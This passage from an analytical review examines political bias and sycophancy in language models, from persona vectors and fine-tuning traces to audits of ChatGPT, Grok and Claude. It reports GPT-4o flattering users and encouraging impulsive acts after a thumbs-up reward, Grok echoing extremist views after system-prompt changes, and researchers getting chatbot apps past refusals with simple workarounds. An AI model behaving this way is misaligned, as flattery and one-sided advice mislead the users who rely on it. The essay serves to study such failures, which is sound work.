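The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Chen and colleagues studied suggested answers, the only cue that left a clear trace in base models. They also compared the base and post-trained versions on questions where both had given in, so their test doesn't measure how often a base model gives in. Both results are possible if base models have heads that can pass on a suggestion, but the suggestion rarely decides the answer until post-training makes that much more common. Post-training probably brought out an existing mechanism for suggested answers, but it may have created more of the behavior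 for the other cues.

### Persona directions form early

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the origin of directions linked to evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humor. They had checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B write about a character with each trait and a character with the opposite trait, then took the difference between the average activations for the two.

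The first usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may have existed earlier, since the method only works once a model can write coherent text. The direction for humor took much longer to form and was still weak at the end of pretraining.

Directions from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model, although they changed during pretraining and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Results were broadly similar for another open model, Apertus 8B, except that early directions for evil had almost no effect on its chat version.

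In Olmo 3, SFT weakened the effect of only the rudeness direction. The evil and sycophancy directions lost much of their effect during DPO. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only "tunes its volume".

That conclusion is too strong, because a weaker steering effect doesn't mean a weaker trait. The effect is how much steering adds to a trait, and a model that already agrees more without steering has less room to change. Blank and colleagues found that DPO made this same model more likely to give in when a user objected.

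Yang and colleagues also found sycophancy directions in the final versions of three open models. They note that an average difference between two sets of activations doesn't show that a model uses that direction to make decisions, so they tested theirs by steering. On a 100-point scale, steering raised SmolLM3's sycophancy from 23 to 49.5 but Olmo 3's only from 27.2 to 28.

### Narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces

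Comparing activations before and after training can also show what the training added. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as presenting false claims about baking as true or giving risky financial advice.

Researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in their activations over the first five tokens. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, its text came to resemble the fine-tuning data. For example, with the difference added, a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences put a cat into a joke about a barista and a physicist.

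An AI agent that had access to these differences and could question the models up to five times identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only question the models identified it for 39%, even with up to 50 questions.

Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow data removed most of the trace, but the model sometimes learned the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to keep a topic active because that topic appears in every example.

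This is a reason for caution about experiments that train a model toward one view or on insecure code. Their internal effects may be much easier to find than those of a commercial chatbot's post-training, which covers many subjects. Chat training also changes a model's behavior a great deal without leaving this trace, so failing to find the trace doesn't prove that training changed nothing.

*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that neurons linked to social bias stayed in almost the same layers across eight post-training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The paper concludes that post-training has little or no effect on how these neurons encode bias. However, later parts of the network can use the neurons' output differently even if the neurons stay in the same layers.

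### Representing a view is not holding it

A model needs some representation of partisanship to predict what a senator will write next, summarize both sides of a debate, or detect that its own draft favors one side. Even a perfectly neutral model would therefore probably have a partisan direction, so finding one doesn't show that a model has a hidden opinion.

Steering a model toward an opinion doesn't prove that the model secretly holds it. Tam could push the chat model to the left or to the right on the same question, and it can't secretly hold both positions. Steering is a bit like asking the model to write a speech for one party, which most chat models can do whatever their default behavior is. It shows that the model can still express a view if something brings it out, but not that the model would tend toward that view without steering.

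The same problem affects claims that a concept has been removed. A probe may fail because the information has moved to other layers or because a single direction can't capture it. The model may also retain the concept without applying it, as in Sun and colleagues' race-blindness explanation.

### Evidence that could separate suppression from removal

To test Tam's claim better, researchers could train separate probes on the base and chat versions, using the same prompt format and keeping each politician's tweets together. They could then disable whatever makes the chat model neutral, without pushing the model toward either party. If the base model's particular mix of stances returned, including which side it favored on each issue, that would be good evidence of suppression, but incoherent answers or random side-taking would not be.

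Researchers would also need to rule out the effects of disturbing the network in general. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* did this by comparing its directions with random ones of the same strength. Subtracting its directions corrected 7% to 20% of the errors that the cues had caused in chat models, while subtracting random ones corrected less than 5%. The directions matter, but they are only part of the mechanism, because most of the errors remained.

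As another test, researchers could fine-tune the chat model on a little text unrelated to politics and see whether the old stances return. Training it on partisan answers would be less informative, because those answers could teach the stances again.

Behavioral tests can help identify which tendencies are stable enough to look for inside the network. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a popular butterfly, and then put each choice into 30 everyday situations. In Olmo 3 7B, the share of choices with a strong preference that persisted in these situations rose only from 9.8% in the base model to 12.6% after all post-training, while the share with a strong preference that did not persist rose from 8.0% to 38.9%.

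Preferences that survived were also more likely to match the base model's top answer. If political stances follow the same pattern, much of what post-training appears to add could depend on the wording of the prompt.

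## Audits and incidents involving deployed chatbots

The companies behind the most popular chatbots keep their weights and checkpoints private, so outsiders can't run probes on them or compare one training stage with the next. Auditors ask these chatbots questions and grade the answers instead. The answers depend on the model's training, but also on several things that a company or user can change without retraining the model:

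| Influence on the answer | Who controls it | How an outsider can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | Usually impossible without the base model or checkpoints |
| System prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's message) | The developer, or the company that built the app | Write different ones and compare |
| Search results | The search tool, and the model through its queries | Turn search off |
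| Memory of earlier conversations | The app and the user | Turn memory off in the same account |
| Wording of the question | The user or auditor | Reword it |

Many auditors test models through the API, the interface programmers use to send requests. These requests don't include the chatbot app's system prompt or the user's history, so an API audit may not describe what people see in the app.

### The dispute over the Washington Post's test

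In June 2026, the Washington Post published *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them*, a count of how often each model gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only a left-leaning view in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one.

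The Post's system prompt told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level. A critic reran the test on two of the models and removed the unusual conditions one after another:

| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the same prompt | Similar | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
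| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The 30-word limit is hard to defend in a test of balance because it barely leaves room for one argument. It does show which side a model presents when it has to choose, but that makes the test a kind of forced-choice test, with the same weaknesses as a questionnaire.

The rest of the system prompt also had a large effect, possibly by accident. It included an instruction not to give "the essay" a title, and essays often argue for one side. The critic's follow-up tests suggested that this instruction was responsible, but the differences were within the margin of error.

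Removing the fringe questions is more debatable. The Post treated "yes" as the right-leaning answer to whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, although most Republicans would probably answer "no". The critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. That is a sensible rule for measuring balance on contested issues, but the critic chose the cutoff after the Post had published its results. Removing the system prompt accounted for about 46 points of GPT-5.5's 64-point drop, and removing questions accounted for the other 18.

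A model can present both sides and still favor one. The critic had two newer AI models rejudge the answers to the remaining questions. They found at least a slight preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's, but rated only 10.5% of GPT-5.5's answers as solidly left. OpenAI and Anthropic made both the judges and the models being judged, although the critic checked some of the ratings by hand.

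The Post's 80% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how one-sided GPT-5.5 is in ordinary use, though the model probably still leans mildly left. The critic's rerun doesn't establish what ChatGPT users see either, because ChatGPT adds its own system prompt.

### Other tasks give other leanings

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a Stanford study in which more than 10,000 people rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant. Using human raters avoids relying on AI judges, but people can perceive a slant in an answer because of its tone or because they dislike an accurate fact.

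In *Invisible coalition partner*, Barmettler (2026) found that 66 models converged on a center-left position in abstract questionnaires, but this didn't carry over to concrete policy decisions such as referendums. The language of the question sometimes mattered more than its political content. Mistral's model approved 17% of proposals when asked in German and 82% when asked in Romansh, a language spoken in Switzerland. GPT-5.4's answers were 98% consistent across languages.

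*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) is a large audit of writing tasks tied to Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. It combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from popular voting-advice websites, with 77 kinds of writing task, such as speeches and opinion pieces. Each prompt had neutral, positive and negative versions, which gave 148,302 responses across six models.

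Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each response from exclusively supportive to exclusively opposed. On neutral prompts, GPT mostly gave neutral or ambivalent responses on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on only nine, and on 50 it mostly gave exclusively supportive responses. No model mostly opposed any proposal.

This last result probably reflects the prompts. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites the model to argue in favor. The scores for individual proposals also fit this explanation. They run from −2 (opposed) to +2 (supportive):

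| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Imprison children | +1.40 | +0.63 |

The other five models supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act, so much of their support came from agreeing with the prompt. Grok went against the prompt's wording on the third gender, so its conservative lean on gender is harder to explain as agreement. Barmettler found the opposite pattern in Grok's votes on referendums, which were mostly no whatever the proposal's political direction.

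Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, although Grok was almost exactly as close to the right-wing Moderates. No difference between parties remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The distance measure is another reason for caution. The parties' positions are coded as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero. A model that stayed neutral on every proposal would score 0 throughout, so it would come out closest to the party with the mildest answers. Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) says the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics, but a small distance can come from either moderation or neutrality. The researchers also haven't finished checking the AI ratings against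 human ones.

### Forced to pick a candidate

On October 21, 2026, the research studio Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races in the US midterm elections. It told the models to give one name and not to hedge. The models could search the web, and they answered three times for each race.

Grok recommended the Republican 92% of the time and GPT recommended the Democrat 97% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch story. These percentages leave out refusals. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, reports the counts from Convovo's public data, which give this breakdown:

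| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 (75%) | 86 (6%) |
| Republican | 29 (2%) | 952 (66%) |
| Other | 13 (1%) | 24 (2%) |
| Refusal | 313 (22%) | 375 (26%) |

The title of IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) is misleading because the 92% isn't a share of races. The models still differed greatly, and both often picked against the local favorite. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

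OpenAI replied that the API doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT, and that the prompt explicitly demanded a recommendation. Convovo had itself found that both consumer apps refused to answer the question. These are fair reasons not to treat the result as typical advice to voters, but they don't explain why nearly all of GPT's picks went to one party. The API's behavior also matters because other companies build products on it. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, later got the apps to answer with simple workarounds, and their picks largely matched the earlier ones.

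Convovo then turned off search and gave the models the candidates' names and parties. In a sample of 30 races, GPT picked 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times. Grok declined 27 times and picked three Democrats. Across all 479 races, Grok refused on all three attempts in 441 and GPT did so in 43.

Parikh concludes that GPT's lean is in its weights, while Grok's comes from what it searches for and reads. The conclusion about GPT is plausible because its lean persisted without search, though the test can't show which stage of training produced it. The conclusion about Grok is weaker because its frequent refusals left few picks from which to judge its lean, and the change in the prompt could have caused some of those refusals.

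Each API request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens that Convovo hadn't written and couldn't see or remove. If these tokens contained political instructions, Grok's picks could reflect those instructions as well as its training and search results.

Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center (APARC) reports that researchers tested five models from three companies before Japan's February 2026 general election. The models overwhelmingly directed voters with left-leaning policy positions to the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers attribute this to the information the models could retrieve through search, and suggest that retrieval may shape voting advice as much as training does.

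The sources a model uses may depend on the question. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources five models used when voters asked about the 2026 Senate races, and found that Grok favored the New York Times. When Convovo required models to name a candidate, Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and posts from X for 41%.

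### What ChatGPT's memory adds

The field audit in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), is better evidence about ordinary use because it tested the app that people have. In the last days before the midterms, CITP's researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races.

Participants installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT the same election questions through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. They had told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT. Two AI judges from different companies scored the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (most favorable to Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to Republicans). The judges were not told whether memory was on.

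Asking twice under each setting matters because it shows how much ChatGPT's answers vary when the setting stays the same. An answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved toward the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

The judges found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 ChatGPT answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources.

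The effect is small and the results are preliminary. But the design is strong, because the same person asked the same questions through the same account and only the memory setting changed. The evidence that memory caused the shift is therefore much stronger than Convovo's evidence that search caused Grok's picks.

The audit probably misses some personalization because ChatGPT can often still see a user's name and approximate location when memory is off, so answers in both settings may be personalized. The design also doesn't show whether ChatGPT was flattering users or answering concerns they had raised before. A user who often asks about medical bills might reasonably get an answer that says more about healthcare, even if that emphasis favors one party.

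### How much of the variation comes from system prompts

A company's system prompt can change a model's apparent politics much more than memory did in the Princeton audit. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, on a 70-item political questionnaire. Each model answered every item ten times under each of 13 system prompts, 12 describing political personas from moderate to extreme and one without a persona, for a total of 63,700 responses.

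The prompts accounted for about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% of the variation in scores for social tradition versus progress. Differences between the models accounted for less than 3% of either. The interaction between prompt and model accounted for another 5% to 8%, meaning that the same prompt moved some models' scores further than others'.

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, seem to have found the reverse. They gave seven models several political questionnaires, using ten differently worded prompts. Differences between the models accounted for more than 90% of the variation, and differences in wording for less than 2%.

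Bućan and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the difference in prompts. Theirs told the model to be someone else, while Sakhawat and colleagues changed only the wording. Suppose two models normally score 40 and 44 on a scale from 0 to 100. If personas push both models to 5 and then to 95, the personas will account for nearly all the variation in scores. But if rewording moves each model by only half a point, nearly all the variation will come from the difference between the models. Each percentage therefore depends on the range of prompts tested, so neither is a general measure of how much system prompts matter.

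The persona experiment mainly shows that models' political answers are easy to change. Their default answers still matter because most users never write a political persona. The test required models to choose one of five fixed options, which may exaggerate how much their answers change.

Bućan and colleagues also found that models' starting positions can distort comparisons between left-wing and right-wing personas. The most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models 52 points on average, compared with 38 for the left-wing one, but six of the seven models started on the left and so had further to move. They still ended slightly further from the right-wing extreme than from the left-wing one, so the larger shift doesn't show that models accept right-wing instructions more readily. The same problem affected the experiment in which Weeber and colleagues trained models toward left-wing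 and right-wing views.

### Crediting RLHF without testing a base model

Auditors often find that chat models lean left. They can't tell from the finished models alone whether human feedback caused this, as they often suggest, because the base models might have the same lean. Comparing closed chat models with open ones doesn't solve the problem either, since both have been through post-training.

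Sakhawat and colleagues avoid drawing this conclusion. In their audit of 26 models, 96.3% of placements on the Political Compass were in the left-libertarian quadrant, and the closed models were more culturally progressive than the open ones. They call the difference between open and closed models descriptive and not definitively causal. They also tested matched pairs of Llama 3 models, with negative scores meaning left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social one:

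| Model | Economic score, base → chat | Social score, base → chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −0.62 → −0.99 | −4.62 → −1.33 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.49 → −4.24 | −4.31 → −2.72 |

Both base models were already in the left-libertarian quadrant. Post-training made their answers less libertarian and moved the larger model well to the left on economics. Someone who tested only the chat models might wrongly credit RLHF with putting them in that quadrant.

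These scores are rough evidence, because the researchers recorded whichever permitted answer the model gave the highest probability. The same paper also found that chat models with more libertarian scores on the Political Compass usually had more progressive scores on another questionnaire, SapplyValues. But post-training made both Llama models less libertarian on the Political Compass and more progressive on SapplyValues. The base models may have responded more to the tests' format than to their political content.

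An audit of finished models can't establish that pretraining caused their political lean. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or on their outputs. That could be true, but the Post's results can't distinguish it from other explanations.

### Companies that grade their own models

Developers can see much more than outside auditors, but they have an interest in reporting low bias. They also choose the questions, the definition of bias and usually the AI model that grades the answers.

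In October 2025, OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. The evaluation used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with versions of each question that ranged from liberal to conservative. An AI grader scored the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, escalating the user's political emotion, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models.

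It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 concerned a contested political question, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean bias in 10% of those responses.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts that set the same task from opposite political sides, such as arguing for a policy and arguing against it. A Claude model graded whether both answers were equally helpful and thorough. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

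Two rival models scored higher than Claude, which is some evidence that the grader does not simply favor its own company's model. Anthropic also released the test so that others could run it. But Anthropic had trained Claude to be even-handed in roughly the sense the test measures, so Claude's high score partly shows that the training worked as intended.

By October 2026, Anthropic was reporting even-handedness scores of 99% for three Claude 5.5 models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) notes that the announcement and related pages it checked didn't give the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, ran its own test, with a different design, on two of the models, and a judge from another company found them even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs of mirrored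 prompts. That is encouraging, but the sample is too small to check the 99% figure, since even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

A model that scores high on paired prompts can still lean to one side in other tests. For example, it can write equally good arguments for and against abortion rights on request, but give one side more weight when a user asks a neutral question. The paired test measures something close to steerability, while the Post tried to measure default behavior. Ceren Budak, a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, would like companies to say more clearly which values their systems currently have. That would at least let auditors test a model against its developer's stated aims.

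### GPT-4o's flattery began in training

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI said the model had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its reinforcement learning combined several reward signals, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It acknowledged that user ratings can favor agreeable answers.

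An example with made-up numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose flattering answers score 0.3 lower than candid ones on the main reward but 0.5 higher on user ratings. If ratings count half as much as the main reward, candid answers score 0.05 higher overall. If ratings count equally, flattering answers score 0.2 higher. With a β of 10, a model that starts out flattering users half the time would end up doing so 38% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the outcome even when neither reward is new or badly designed.

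The thumbs-up signal is the leading explanation for the sycophancy. OpenAI's account is credible because the company could see the rewards and had no obvious reason to invent this fault. But the signal isn't proven to be the only cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the ratings. The company also said that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

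OpenAI's usual tests did not detect the update's sycophancy. The update did well on benchmarks, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

In the open models that Yang and colleagues traced, most sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o is an exception, because OpenAI attributes its increase in sycophancy to reinforcement learning.

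### Grok's outbursts began in the prompt

In May 2025, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorization, instructing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said the cause was a change to the code that supplied the bot's instructions, not the underlying language model. The change had been active for about 16 hours. xAI tested the instructions separately and found that the harmful ones included telling Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend politically correct people and telling it to match the tone of the post it was answering. When users posted extremist views, Grok reflected them.

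This explanation is probably right about the trigger, since the outbursts began soon after the change. But the same instructions might not have led another model to praise Hitler, because training determines which instructions a model will follow and how far it will take them. The Decoder blames xAI for neglecting safety guidelines and users for provoking the bot.

Both changes came while Elon Musk was publicly trying to alter Grok's politics. *AI's Political Architecture* describes him as promising a politically neutral Grok while pushing through hasty changes. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. The quizzes can't show whether xAI changed the training, the prompt or both.

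How a company can fix a chatbot's behavior depends on whether the cause is the system prompt or the model's training. xAI could remove the harmful instructions without retraining Grok. OpenAI first edited ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery, but it had to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o to undo what the model had learned. The updated model could still have flattered users under a different system prompt.

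Outsiders can use this difference to test what causes a trait, by running the same model through the API without the app's instructions. If the trait disappears, the prompt probably triggered it, but if it remains, training is the more likely cause. The test works only if the API adds no instructions of its own, which Convovo couldn't establish for Grok 4.7.
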